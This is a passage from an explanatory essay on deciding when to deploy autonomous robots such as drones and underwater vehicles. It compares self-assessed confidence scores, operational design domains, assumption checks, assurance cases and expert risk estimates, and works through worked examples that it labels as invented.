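*U* = Σ (*z* − z\* + 1)*P*(*z*), summed over *z* ≥ z\*

*L* = Σ (z\* − *z*)*P*(*z*), summed over *z* < z\*

GOA = (*U* − *L*)/(*U* + *L*)

The score is 1 if every rollout meets the standard, −1 if none does, and 0 if *U* and *L* are equal. The "+ 1" gives credit for exactly meeting the standard. Without it, a drone that visited three targets every time would have *U* = *L* = 0 against a standard of three, so its score would be undefined.

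Israelsen and colleagues took the ratio of *U* to *L* from finance, where analysts use it to compare investments by their gains above a target and their losses below it. They chose it partly because psychologists have found that people tend to judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In an average, a very good flight can cancel out a bad one, but this ratio keeps gains and losses separate until the final division.

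The 25 rollouts below are invented, but their average of 2.5 targets and standard deviation of 1 match what Conlon and colleagues found in strong wind. The operator's standard is three targets.

| Targets visited | Rollouts | Distance counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 below | 3 below |
| 1 | 3 | 2 below | 6 below |
| 2 | 7 | 1 below | 7 below |
| 3 | 10 | 1 above | 10 above |
| 4 | 4 | 2 above | 8 above |

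The totals are 18 above and 16 below. Dividing by 25 gives *U* = 0.72 and *L* = 0.64, so GOA = 0.08/1.36, or about 0.06. The same rollouts give a score for any other standard:

| Standard | *U* | *L* | GOA | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2.52 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 or more | 1.56 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 3 or more | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 4 or more | 0.16 | 1.48 | −0.80 | 0.16 |

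The last column is the share of rollouts that meet the standard, which is the figure the deployment rule uses. With the threshold of 0.84 from the earlier example, an operator who needs three targets should keep the drone on the ground. If two targets are enough and the stakes are the same, the chance of success equals the threshold, so launching and waiting are equally good.

### Why the score is separate from the reward

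The drone's software is designed to maximize a number called the reward, and Aitken's original score used it. The operator set a minimum total reward, and the system estimated how far above or below that minimum it was likely to finish. Conlon and colleagues replaced the reward with outcomes such as battery level and targets visited, for several reasons.

Designers choose rewards to produce good behavior, not to record what an operator values. The drone gets 10 points for each target and loses 0.01 points per time step for hitting the ground. Taken literally, a single target would more than make up for a crash. The numbers are still reasonable if they make the drone fly well, but an operator can't be expected to know what a total of 20 points means. A designer could also double every reward without changing the drone's behavior, and the operator's minimum score would then be wrong.

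Totals also combine results that an operator would want to keep separate. The doughnut truck loses 100 points for each step before it arrives, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. A truck caught on its first move scores −1,000, the same as a truck that delivers its doughnuts safely after 20 steps. Israelsen and colleagues found that a score based on this total mainly measured whether the truck could arrive quickly and gave little information about whether it could avoid the gang.

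Keeping the two apart also lets the operator change the standard without retraining the system. An operator who cares only about the battery and one who cares only about the number of targets can both get forecasts for the same drone. Their questions don't change how it behaves, so a drone trained to collect targets won't start saving its battery because an operator asks about it.

### What the drone study found

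Conlon and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict the drone's movements, using 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control inputs. To fly a mission, the drone's software generates many possible sequences of control inputs, predicts the result of each with the network and ranks them by reward. Once a second, it carries out only the first step of the best sequence and plans again. To make the forecasts, the researchers ran 25 complete missions in each wind condition in Gazebo, a physics simulator. This description does not establish whether the simulator is accurate enough or whether 25 runs are sufficient.

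These were the averages, with standard deviations in parentheses:

| Outcome | Calm air | 7.07 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The wind roughly halved the remaining battery because the drone had to work harder to hold its course. It hardly changed the average time to the first target but doubled the spread of those times. On some flights the drone seems to have used the wind to get there sooner, while on others it arrived only in the last few seconds of the mission. In calm air, the drone flew either to the three targets on one side or to the three on the other, but in the wind its path wandered.

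Conlon and colleagues translated the scores into five phrases. On their scale, "fair" means roughly even chances and covers scores from about −0.2 to 0.2, "good" starts at 0.2 and "very good" at 0.5. They then gave the answers that a supervisor would receive to three sample questions and a follow-up:

| Question | Calm air | 7.07 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will it finish with at least 40% of its battery? | very good | very bad |
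| Will it visit the first target within 20 seconds? | very good | very good |
| Will it visit four or more targets? | very bad | very bad |
| Will it visit three or more? | very good | even chance |

The last two rows best show the value of this approach. An acceptance test that required four targets would reject the drone in both conditions and reveal nothing else. A supervisor who lowers the standard to three finds that the drone is well suited to the job in calm air but unreliable in the wind.

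The drone scored slightly better in wind than in calm air for visiting four targets, because a few windy flights managed it and no calm ones did. Both scores are so low that the answer is "very bad" either way. But calm air isn't better by every standard, so a single rating for each type of weather could mislead an operator with unusual needs.

### How the score can mislead

A GOA score isn't a probability, though labels such as "very good" make this easy to forget. In calm air, the forecast for finishing with 40% of the battery was "very good". If battery levels followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, the score would be about 0.6, which fits that label, but only about 70% of flights would meet the standard. An operator who requires at least an 84% chance of meeting it should not launch, despite the "very good" forecast.

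The same score can also come from very different chances of success. These three invented drones all score exactly 0.5 against a standard of three targets:

| Drone's record | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|
| Three targets on 90% of flights, none on the rest | 90% |
| Three targets on 75% of flights, two on the rest | 75% |
| Six targets on 43% of flights, two on the rest | 43% |

Only the one with a 90% chance clears the threshold. The one that visits six targets fails more often than it succeeds, but six is so far above the standard that the score compensates for the failures.

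Israelsen and colleagues deliberately distinguish machine self-confidence from the likelihood of success. A high chance of only just succeeding may not deserve much confidence, since a small error in the model could turn those successes into failures. This is a good reason to take margins into account, but GOA ignores the margin when it would matter most. If the standard is 40% of the battery remaining, the score is 1 whether every rollout ends with 41% or with 70%, so it hides that difference just as a pass in an acceptance test would.

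A rare but large failure can also hide behind many small successes, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. The drone study may contain an example. In the wind, confidence in reaching the first target within 20 seconds was "very good", although some flights got there only near the end of the minute. Suppose that 24 flights took 14 seconds and one took 55. That would reproduce the reported average of 16 seconds and standard deviation of 8. The score would be 0.66, still "very good", and the operator would hear nothing about the flight that was 35 seconds late. (Conlon and colleagues report a score of 1 beyond 20 seconds in both conditions, but under their formula that is possible only if no flight is late.)

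The score also depends on how designers group the outcomes. Suppose the standard is to end a flight with at least 40% of the battery, and half of a drone's flights end with 41% and half with 35%. If designers count in steps of 1%, the successes are 2 steps above the standard and the failures 5 below, so the score is −0.43. With bands of 10%, the successes are one step above and the failures one step below, so the score is 0. The operator would hear "bad" in the first case and "fair" in the second, although the flights are the same.

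The same score can produce different phrases, because the Colorado group has changed its cut-offs from paper to paper. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used an earlier score based on rewards, with "good" starting at 0.25 and "very good" at 0.75. The score in the 2024 paper on reassessment runs from 0 to 1, with cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.75, which are equivalent to the drone study's 0.2 and 0.5. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, suggested phrases from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", which sound even more like probabilities.

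The difference is large enough to affect the decision to launch. When the only outcomes are success and failure, GOA equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of success. "Very good" therefore starts at a 75% chance with the drone study's cut-offs and at 87.5% with the 2022 ones. The operator's threshold of 84% lies between them. At an 80% chance, the operator should wait, but the drone would be rated "very good" with the drone study's cut-offs and "good" with the 2022 ones.

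The 2024 paper also prints a different formula, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*L*)). Since *U*/*L* is never negative, this score can't fall below 0.5, so a robot could never report "bad" confidence. For the invented windy flights, the forecast for three or more targets would change from "fair" to "very good". The formula is probably missing a logarithm, because the paper describes the ratio as ranging from negative to positive infinity, which is true only of its logarithm. Software that used the formula as printed would produce badly inflated scores.

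### Ways to repair it

Most of these problems have partial remedies, and Israelsen and colleagues suggest several. Designers can change how much weight the distances get. If they ignore distance and count only successes and failures, the result depends on the chance of success alone. If they square the distances, large failures count for much more. The choice can decide the answer, as the 24 flights that took 14 seconds and the one that took 55 show:

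| Treatment of distance | Score | Phrase in the drone study |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.92 | very good |
| Counted once, as in GOA | 0.66 | very good |
| Squared | −0.02 | fair |

None of these scores is correct for every mission. If a late arrival is useless however late it is, the operator should ignore distance. If the drone is carrying a medicine that spoils in the heat, one very long delay may matter more than several short ones. Israelsen and colleagues prefer to count distance once because average gains and losses are easier to understand than squared ones, but they accept the risk that the average will hide a large failure.

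It also helps to score each outcome separately. A crash after the third target doesn't reduce the number of targets visited, so an operator who asks only about targets would never hear of it. Adding the question "Will it land undamaged?" solves that. But separate scores don't give the chance that everything will go well on the same flight. If a drone has an 84% chance of visiting enough targets and an 84% chance of saving enough battery, its chance of doing both could be anywhere from 68% to 84%. Estimating that chance requires counting the rollouts that met both standards.

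The most useful remedy may be a *confidence profile*, which gives the score for a range of standards. In the invented example, confidence is 0.77 for two targets and 0.06 for three, so an operator can see how much it rises if they require only two. A profile also distinguishes the drone that always lands with 41% of its battery from the one that always lands with 70%. Both score 1 for a standard of 40%, but for a standard of 50% the first scores −1 and the second still scores 1.

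But a profile shown to an operator could just as well give probabilities. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, did this for a simulated two-jointed arm that pushes a ball to a target. They trained a neural network as the world model and used it to simulate 100 attempts from the same starting position. Their method gave 83% confidence that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would exceed 0.8 m/s.

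An operator can compare a forecast of 83% directly with a threshold of 84%. After enough forecasts, anyone can check whether events with an 83% forecast happen about 83% of the time. A GOA score of 0.6 is harder to check because it doesn't correspond to any particular frequency.

In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, Frasca and Scheutz (2022) also simulate a task to estimate the chance of success, and their method adds the expected time to completion and the point at which the robot is most likely to fail. Knowing the likely point of failure could help an operator who is free to change the mission. If the drone usually runs into trouble on the way to one distant target, the operator can drop that target and run the forecast again.

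For a launch decision, a few probabilities and a description of the worst rollouts are therefore more useful than a GOA score on its own. In the invented example, the operator might learn that the drone has a 56% chance of visiting three or more targets and an 84% chance of visiting two or more, and that one simulated flight in 25 visited none. This summary is short enough to read before a launch, and it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of "good". GOA could still be useful for ranking many possible missions by both the likelihood and the size of success, provided someone checks the probabilities before choosing one.

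Whichever form the answer takes, the operator still has to supply a sensible standard, which Israelsen and colleagues expect to be difficult in some settings. The system also needs a way to simulate whole tasks, which some learned controllers lack. The Colorado framework assesses how a system makes decisions but assumes that its perception works, so a drone that couldn't recognize its targets in fog might still get a high score for visiting them. A simulator will also usually produce a forecast for any wind speed someone enters, even one much higher than its designers checked.

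## The case for deploying only in conditions the evidence covers

Some people accept that no one can predict the outcome of every mission, and would use a simpler method than forecasting. They would list the conditions in which the system has a good record, check before each launch that current conditions are on the list, and extend the list as experience grows. If the drone has flown reliably in winds of up to 5 m/s and today's wind is 7 m/s, the operator keeps it on the ground without having to work out how many targets it would have visited.

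One clear advantage of a record of real flights over a simulation is that it reflects everything that affected those flights, including effects that nobody understood. If turbulence behind a row of trees regularly upsets the drone, flights near trees will reveal the problem even if the simulator's designers never thought of it. An operator who flies only in conditions the record covers benefits from this without having to explain the effects.

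*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) separates a robot's capability (what it can accomplish and how widely) from assurance (the evidence and reasoning that support confidence in its behavior under stated conditions). Better planning and learning increase capability, but they don't show that a particular behavior meets a task's requirements. A new version of the drone's software might cope well with strong wind, but the operator keeps the current wind limit until there is evidence that it does.

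### Stating the conditions

The *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars, is the stated set of conditions in which designers intend a system to operate. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the standard scale of driving automation, on which a car at level 3 or 4 drives itself only in limited conditions and a car at level 5 can drive safely in all conditions. For any car below level 5, someone has to state the limits, which might include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day.

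A design domain, however, describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A designer can include a 10 m/s wind in a drone's design domain before anyone has flown the drone in one. An operator who wants to rely on evidence needs to know which part of the domain the tests covered and what they showed there.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, ties every claim that a robot is trustworthy to six things. For the drone, a complete claim might look like this invented example:

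| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System configuration | Release 3.1 of the planning software, full battery |
| Tasks | Visit at least three of six targets within 60 seconds |
| Embodiment (the physical machine) | The 2.6 kg fixed-wing airframe, no payload |
| Environment | Daylight, no rain, open ground, steady wind of up to 5 m/s |
| Authority | One supervisor, who can order a landing at any time |
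| Evidence | 59 flights in these conditions, all successful |

The test conditions include who had authority to intervene, which is easy to forget. If a supervisor stepped in during some of the test flights, the record describes the drone and the supervisor together and provides little evidence of how the drone would fly unattended. The supervisor also needs a safe order to give. Stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air.

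The framework also grades such claims from T0, for a system that hasn't been shown to be trustworthy, to T5, for one that stays trustworthy while its owners update it under proper controls. A grade applies only to the system, tasks and conditions in the claim, and it isn't a certificate.

A claim about a system can stop being true when the system changes. Hobbs and colleagues describe how NASA engineers qualify a spacecraft design once, with some of the tests at the extremes of the expected environment. The result covers every unit they build as long as the design stays the same. This approach suits hardware better than software. If the drone's developer retrains its neural network every month, the operator can't simply add last month's flights to this month's record.

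The Department of Defense guidebook suggests *code isolation* as a partial solution. Developers keep safety-critical software, such as flight control, separate from everything else, so that a change to noncritical software needs only limited retesting. This keeps the existing evidence valid when the developer changes the map display, but not when the new release contains a different network for choosing the route.

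Adding conditions to a claim makes it safer but less useful, because a drone can't visit its targets on days when it isn't allowed to fly. If each condition holds on 95% of days, independently of the others, ten conditions will all hold on only 60% of days, and 20 conditions on only 36%.

Separate limits can also hide untested combinations. Suppose testers flew the drone in 5 m/s winds on warm days and at 0 °C on calm days. A cold, windy day is within both limits, but nobody has flown the drone in those conditions. The combination could well be harder than either condition alone, because cold reduces a battery's capacity and wind makes the drone use more of it.

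### Checking the assumptions behind a design

An operator can compare the wind with a limit by reading a meter. Other conditions are harder to check, and one approach is to have software test the designers' assumptions. This approach grew out of work at Brigham Young University, where *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich) proposed judging a robot by how well its models and decision methods match the world. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called *assumption-alignment tracking*. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) developed the method further and tried it on a physical robot.

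One of their examples is a simulated robot that has to reach its charger within a time limit, using a camera that looks down on a maze. Its mapping software assumes that the robot is the only blue object and the charger the only red one. Its route planner assumes that nothing else moves. Its controller assumes that the wheels turn at the expected speed. The method works as follows:

1. The designers list the assumptions and write a small program, an *alignment checker*, to test each one. They also write a few *progress checkers*, which measure things like the robot's average speed so far.
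2. The robot attempts the task many times, in good conditions and bad. The software records the checkers' readings and a ratio, *η*, which is the time the robot actually took divided by the time the planner expected. If the robot took twice as long as planned, *η* = 2.
3. On a new attempt, the software finds the past readings most similar to the current ones. Each gives a prediction: total time = time elapsed + *η* × the planner's estimate of the time remaining.
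4. The chance of success is the share of these predictions that fall within the time limit, with closer matches counting for more.

Suppose the planner expects a trip of 100 seconds and the limit is 220 seconds. Three similar past cases have ratios of 1.1, 1.6 and 3.0, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the expected time by each ratio gives predicted trips of 110, 160 and 300 seconds. The first two are within the limit, so the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%. The method therefore makes a forecast as well as checking a boundary, but it uses past attempts instead of simulated future ones.

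Cao and colleagues ran the charger task 41 times in each of four mazes while varying the camera's noise and distortion and the robot's speed and steering. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They then used the runs from two mazes to predict success in the other two, which had different layouts. Runs that went on to fail had, on average, a much lower predicted chance of success from early in the task.

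The physical robot was an arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. Cao and colleagues recorded 30 runs for training and 30 for testing. In two thirds of each set, they changed camera settings such as brightness and hue, which often made the robot miss blocks or misidentify them. The predictions again separated successes from failures early in the runs. Alignment checkers worked better than progress checkers at that stage, as one would expect, because a robot that has just started has made little progress to measure.

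Alignment checkers are therefore the more useful kind before a launch, as long as the system can observe the conditions that matter. In a third task, the robot could sense only the squares next to it in a maze, and the predictions took longer to become accurate. A drone on the ground is probably more like that robot than like one that can see the whole maze, because its software can check the battery, the camera and the wind at the launch point, but not the gusts around the farthest target.

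The checks also take a lot of work. The software that drove the robot to its charger was about 1,100 lines long, and the software that assessed it was more than 2,700. Some of the assessment software may be unnecessary, since the checkers that tested only the sensors did nearly as well as the full set in this task.

One experiment shows that detecting unfamiliar conditions is different from predicting their outcome. The training runs included robots that drifted slightly to one side, with a drift setting between −2 and 2. Cao and colleagues then changed the setting to −4.5 in the middle of a run, which made the robot drive in circles. The checkers detected the broken assumptions, but the software kept predicting success for a long time. The most similar cases in its records were robots with a mild drift, many of which had reached the charger.

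An operator who followed the forecast would have let the robot continue. A simpler rule, to stop whenever the readings fall outside those in the training runs, would have prevented this. Cao and colleagues recommend adding a check of this kind. A follow-up paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), added an estimate of whether the first prediction is correct.

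### Comparing a scene with the training data

Designers can list at least some of the assumptions behind software they wrote themselves. A neural network learns its behavior from examples, so there may be no such list, and its training data may be the best available guide to its limits.

*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to trajectory planners, the software that chooses a self-driving car's path over the next few seconds. Its method first turns each moment of driving into a *knowledge graph*, a network whose points represent things and whose links represent relationships between them. The points include stretches of lane, crosswalks, the car itself and other road users. A link might record that a bus is on a particular stretch of lane, or that one stretch leads to another.

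A program can search these graphs for patterns. Braat and colleagues chose nine, such as driving on a straight road, approaching an intersection, entering a roundabout and having a vehicle ahead. Two scenes count as the same type if they contain the same combination of patterns. The competence score combines how often a type of scene appears in the training data with how complicated the current scene is:

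coverage = min(*n*, *c*)/*n*

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Here *c* is the number of training scenes of the same type, and *n* is the number the designers consider sufficient. Complexity is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, and the demands of nearby traffic. Traffic demands increase with the car's speed and as other road users get closer.

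Braat and colleagues applied this to about 179,000 scenes from Singapore and 72,000 from Boston. They trained a planner on the Singapore data, tested it on Boston, and compared its errors with the competence scores. Errors fell as competence rose, as they should if the score works, but the correlations were only between −0.087 and −0.103. These are statistically significant, but a correlation of −0.1 means the score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the errors. Predicted paths that ended more than two meters from the true path even became more common as competence rose from the lowest scores to the middle ones.

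Such a weak relationship can't support a decision about any single scene. In one example with low competence, the correct action was to stay stationary behind the vehicle ahead, and the planner did so. Braat and colleagues also point out that their graphs leave out information that could matter, including traffic lights and, because each graph is a snapshot, how the traffic is changing.

None of the nine patterns records which side of the road traffic drives on, though it is the left in Singapore and the right in Boston. A Boston intersection can therefore count as well covered even if all the training was on left-hand traffic. The count can also exaggerate experience. A car that waits at an intersection for one minute can add 120 nearly identical scenes, because the snapshots are half a second apart.

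Multiplying coverage by simplicity causes another problem, as these invented scenes show:

| Scene | Coverage | Complexity | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and simple | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Familiar but complex | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Less familiar but simple | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| New but simple | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

More training data of the same type would help with the less familiar of the two scenes that score 0.45 but not, by this measure, with the complex one, which already has full coverage. An operator who wants to know only whether the evidence covers today's conditions should look at coverage alone.

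For now, the method is more useful for showing developers what their data lacks. In the Singapore data, it found only 508 scenes with a roundabout, and 5,457 scenes that matched none of the patterns. In a similar case, the car seems to have been in a parking lot. A developer could collect more data on roundabouts and parking lots, or exclude both from the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

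### Assurance cases and task-based certification

Even a good check of today's conditions is only part of the reason to launch. Someone also has to show that the drone works in those conditions and that the supervisor can apply the check correctly. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends putting the whole argument in writing as an *assurance case*. Its authors start with a main claim, such as "the drone is fit to visit targets in winds of up to 5 m/s", and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. They also record possible objections, called *defeaters*, and answer them. A short assurance case for the drone might contain the following:

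| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| In steady wind of up to 5 m/s, the drone visits at least three targets on at least 95% of flights | 59 flights without a failure | Few of the flights took place near the 5 m/s limit |
| The supervisor can tell whether the wind is within the limit | A comparison of the hand-held wind meter with a weather station | The wind is usually stronger at flying height than on the ground |
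| If the wind rises during a flight, the drone can still land safely | 20 landings in an 8 m/s wind | The battery was nearly full each time |

Each defeater could lead to a different change. If only ten of the flights took place near the limit, they support a reliability of only about 74% there under the zero-failure rule for acceptance tests. The testers could make more flights near the limit or lower it. The supervisor could use a stricter limit for readings taken on the ground. The testers also need to repeat the landing tests with a low battery.

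The guidebook warns that assurance cases take time to write and maintain, and that it can be hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If someone is 95% sure of each of the three claims, and the conclusion depends on all of them, they may be only 85% sure of the conclusion, though a tidy diagram can make the argument look stronger.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a real drone that inspects underground mines. GPS doesn't work there and the drone can lose its signal, so the engineers concentrated on whether it could retrace its path and land safely after a failure. They analyzed what could go wrong, from flying too close to a wall to causing an explosion, and gathered evidence from laboratory experiments and a simulated mine. Another example in the report shows why the source of the evidence matters. Engineers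 testing software for grasping space debris found limitations in the physical hardware when they checked some requirements that the software had seemed to meet in simulation.

*Task-based certification* gives the operator the result in a simpler form. Evaluators certify a system for particular tasks in its intended environment, rather than for everything or nothing, and add more tasks as it improves. The guidebook compares this to people gaining qualifications in stages during training. The drone might first be certified for daylight flights in winds of up to 5 m/s, then for night flights, and later for stronger winds. Evaluators can withhold a certificate for any task where the evidence is too weak.

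This also gives the developer a way to widen the boundary. Somebody has to fly in a 6 m/s wind before there is any evidence about it, but the first flights can be over an empty field, where nothing depends on the result, rather than on a real mission. According to the guidebook, the main drawbacks are the cost of building realistic test scenarios and the subjectivity of grading complex decisions.

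### Autosub3 under the ice

Some missions have to operate in conditions that the existing record doesn't cover. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, UK, designed and operated Autosub3, an uncrewed research submarine. In January 2009, a British and American expedition took it to Pine Island Bay in Antarctica to explore the water beneath a floating glacier. A submarine that breaks down in open water can usually float to the surface and wait for a ship, but under hundreds of meters of ice it is probably lost. The centre had already lost an earlier vehicle, Autosub2, under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

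*Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) explains how the risk estimate worked. Autosub3 had a history of faults and incidents but had never been lost, so eight experts judged the probability that each fault would have led to the loss of the vehicle. They made separate judgements for open water, coastal water, sea ice and ice shelves. A fault that forces the vehicle to surface is a nuisance in open water but could cause its loss under an ice shelf.

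Brito and colleagues then turned these judgments into a probability of surviving a mission of a given length. They adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In the ordinary version, the estimate falls with each death. In the adapted version, it falls with each fault, by an amount that depends on how dangerous the experts considered the fault:

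chance of surviving to distance *x* = product of (1 − *pᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all faults that occurred before *x*

Here *pᵢ* is the experts' probability of loss from fault *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number of recorded missions that went at least as far as the point where it occurred. An invented history with two faults shows how much the environment can matter:

| Fault | Missions that got that far | Probability of loss in open water | Probability of loss under an ice shelf |
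|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation failure at 5 km | 20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Motor fault at 30 km | 8 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

In open water, the chance of surviving a mission of more than 30 km is 0.995 × 0.9975, or about 99%. Under the ice shelf, it is 0.96 × 0.95, or about 91%. The two estimates are based on the same faults and differ only because the experts judged the consequences of those faults differently in each environment.

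Someone still has to decide whether 91% is good enough. In the Southampton process, the vehicle's owner did this by setting an acceptable probability of loss, which the engineers compared with their estimate. This limit corresponds to the greatest tolerable chance of failure in the deployment rule. With the invented figures, the chance of losing the vehicle is about 24% over three missions and 42% over six. An owner who accepted a 25% risk for the whole expedition would allow three missions. If the scientists wanted more missions, the engineers would first have to reduce the risk, for example by fixing the navigation fault.

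According to Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments*, risk assessment of this kind is highly subjective, and the experts often have no statistics on past failures. The Southampton process made the assessment more formal, and the resulting estimate was an important factor in managing the expedition. Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions under the glacier, which covered about 500 km. That doesn't show that the estimate was accurate, because even with a 42% risk of loss, the vehicle would have been more likely than not to survive.

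A strict rule against deploying outside the conditions on record would have kept Autosub3 out from under the glacier. Experts used their judgment to extend the evidence from familiar waters to less familiar ones, and the method shows which part came from the fault history and which from opinion. But the method can't account for faults that occur only under ice, because a history gathered elsewhere doesn't include them. If the sonar tended to mistake the underside of the ice for the seabed, years of open-water missions would not reveal it.

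### Problems with relying on a boundary

Incomplete lists are a problem for every method that depends on naming conditions or assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues prefer to simulate whole tasks partly for this reason, and experiments by Cao and colleagues give some support for that choice. In one run in the simulated maze, new walls appeared after 15 moves. A checker detected the change on the next move, but the forecast based on alignment checkers fell for only two moves and then recovered, because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From about move 29, the robot kept hitting walls. Nobody had written an alignment checker for collisions, so that forecast didn't respond until move 36.

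In another run, an experimenter moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving objects wasn't working properly, and alignment checkers predicted success for a full minute. Progress checkers revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. They are a useful safeguard because they respond to any cause of poor progress, even an unanticipated one. But they work only once the task has begun, so they can't help an operator decide whether to launch.

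The opposite mistake is to hold a system back because of a difference that doesn't matter. During one run with the arm, the lighting changed slightly by accident and several checkers reported violations. The robot still finished in just under a minute. Cao and colleagues' software had been trained on similar cases and correctly predicted success, but a rule that allowed no violations would have stopped the robot unnecessarily. With enough checkers, some will report a problem on almost every run.

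Familiar conditions don't guarantee success either. The evidence covers calm air better than any other condition, yet the drone never visited four targets in calm air in the simulations by Conlon and colleagues. An operator who checks only whether today's weather is within the limits would launch a four-target mission that is almost certain to fail. A claim therefore has to specify the outcome as well as the conditions.

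Like a fixed requirement, a fixed boundary does not adjust to what is at stake. In the earlier example of someone lying injured in the search area, a 40% chance of success was enough to justify a launch. If the wind is 6 m/s and the limit is 5 m/s, the drone's chance is quite likely above 40%, and keeping it on the ground would be the worse choice. Hobbs and colleagues mention the remedy of offering several modes with different safety buffers. The drone could have a limit of 5 m/s for routine flights and 8 m/s for emergencies. To set the higher limit, however, someone has to forecast how quickly performance declines as the wind rises.

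Supporters of a boundary can reply that, despite these problems, it doesn't need a model of outcomes. Their best evidence is the robot that drove in circles. Its software was wrong about what would happen, but its sensor readings were enough to show that the situation was unlike anything in training. A boundary is also easy to use. A supervisor with ten days of training can compare a wind meter's reading with a number on a card, and anyone can check afterwards whether they did it correctly.

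The reply is mostly right, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. Every flight has a new date and different clouds, which the operator ignores because they shouldn't affect the drone. That judgment is a prediction, though a much easier one than how many targets the drone will visit. As with mapping test results, engineers can make it more confidently for wind or payload than for a neural network that interprets camera images. The weak correlations that Braat and colleagues found show how little a reasonable-looking list of features may capture. Until there are better measures, an operator could limit a camera-based system to places and seasons in which it has already worked well. This would rule out many missions that would have succeeded, but nobody would need to know which features of a place the network depends on.

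## Whether a system's own forecast counts as evidence

When a mission goes beyond the conditions on record, the operator needs a prediction, and the system itself is often the quickest source. The drone's software already contains its plan, flight model and uncertainty estimates. Israelsen and colleagues point out that users, and even designers, can't readily see how such a system makes decisions. Someone who doesn't know that the drone replans every second, for example, will probably predict its path badly.

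Critics answer that a system with a wrong model of the world will be wrong about itself too. Suppose the drone's software underestimates how much a headwind drains the battery. That error will lead it to choose routes that are too long and to forecast that the battery will last, so the failure won't show up in the forecast.

Israelsen and colleagues favor self-assessment but accept much of this criticism. They compare the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability. Their framework offers some protection because it also scores the system's model and planning method and lets the operator set the standard. But they concede that the protection is limited because most of the data still comes from the system's "own rendition of the task". They therefore want someone to compare the forecasts with actual performance.

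### Sampling error and model error

A forecast based on rollouts can be wrong because there were too few of them (*sampling error*) or because the simulator differs from the real world (*model error*). Running more rollouts reduces only the sampling error.

Sampling error is large with 25 rollouts, the number used in the drone study. If all 25 succeed, the zero-failure rule puts the success rate above 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.887, with 95% confidence, which clears the operator's threshold of 0.84. A single failure lowers the bound to about 0.82, so all 25 must succeed to clear the threshold at this confidence level. In the invented example of windy flights, 14 of the 25 rollouts visited at least three targets, which gives an estimate of 56% with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 76%.

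This is cheap to fix. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, longer runs on the laptop used in the drone study would give these results:

| Rollouts | Time | 95% interval if 56% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 47 seconds | 35% to 76% |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 46% to 66% |
| 400 | 13 minutes | 51% to 61% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 55% to 57% |

However, these intervals describe the success rate in the simulator. Suppose 8,800 of 10,000 rollouts succeed. The interval is then 87.4% to 88.6%, well above the threshold of 84%. With the values used earlier (*B* = 10, *L* = 40 and *A* = 2), the operator expects a launch to be worth 4 on average. If the simulator is five percentage points too optimistic, the true success rate is 83% and a launch is worth only 1.5, less than the alternative's 2, so the operator should wait. If the simulator is 13 points too optimistic, a launch loses 2.5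 on average. Another 10,000 rollouts would narrow the interval but not correct the simulator's error.

The drone study can't show how large its model error is, because the same simulator, Gazebo, produced both the flights that trained the drone's neural network and the rollouts behind each forecast. If the network had learned Gazebo's physics badly, the rollouts would probably have revealed it, because the drone would have flown badly in Gazebo. But they couldn't reveal a difference between Gazebo and real air, and the study didn't use real flights to check for one.

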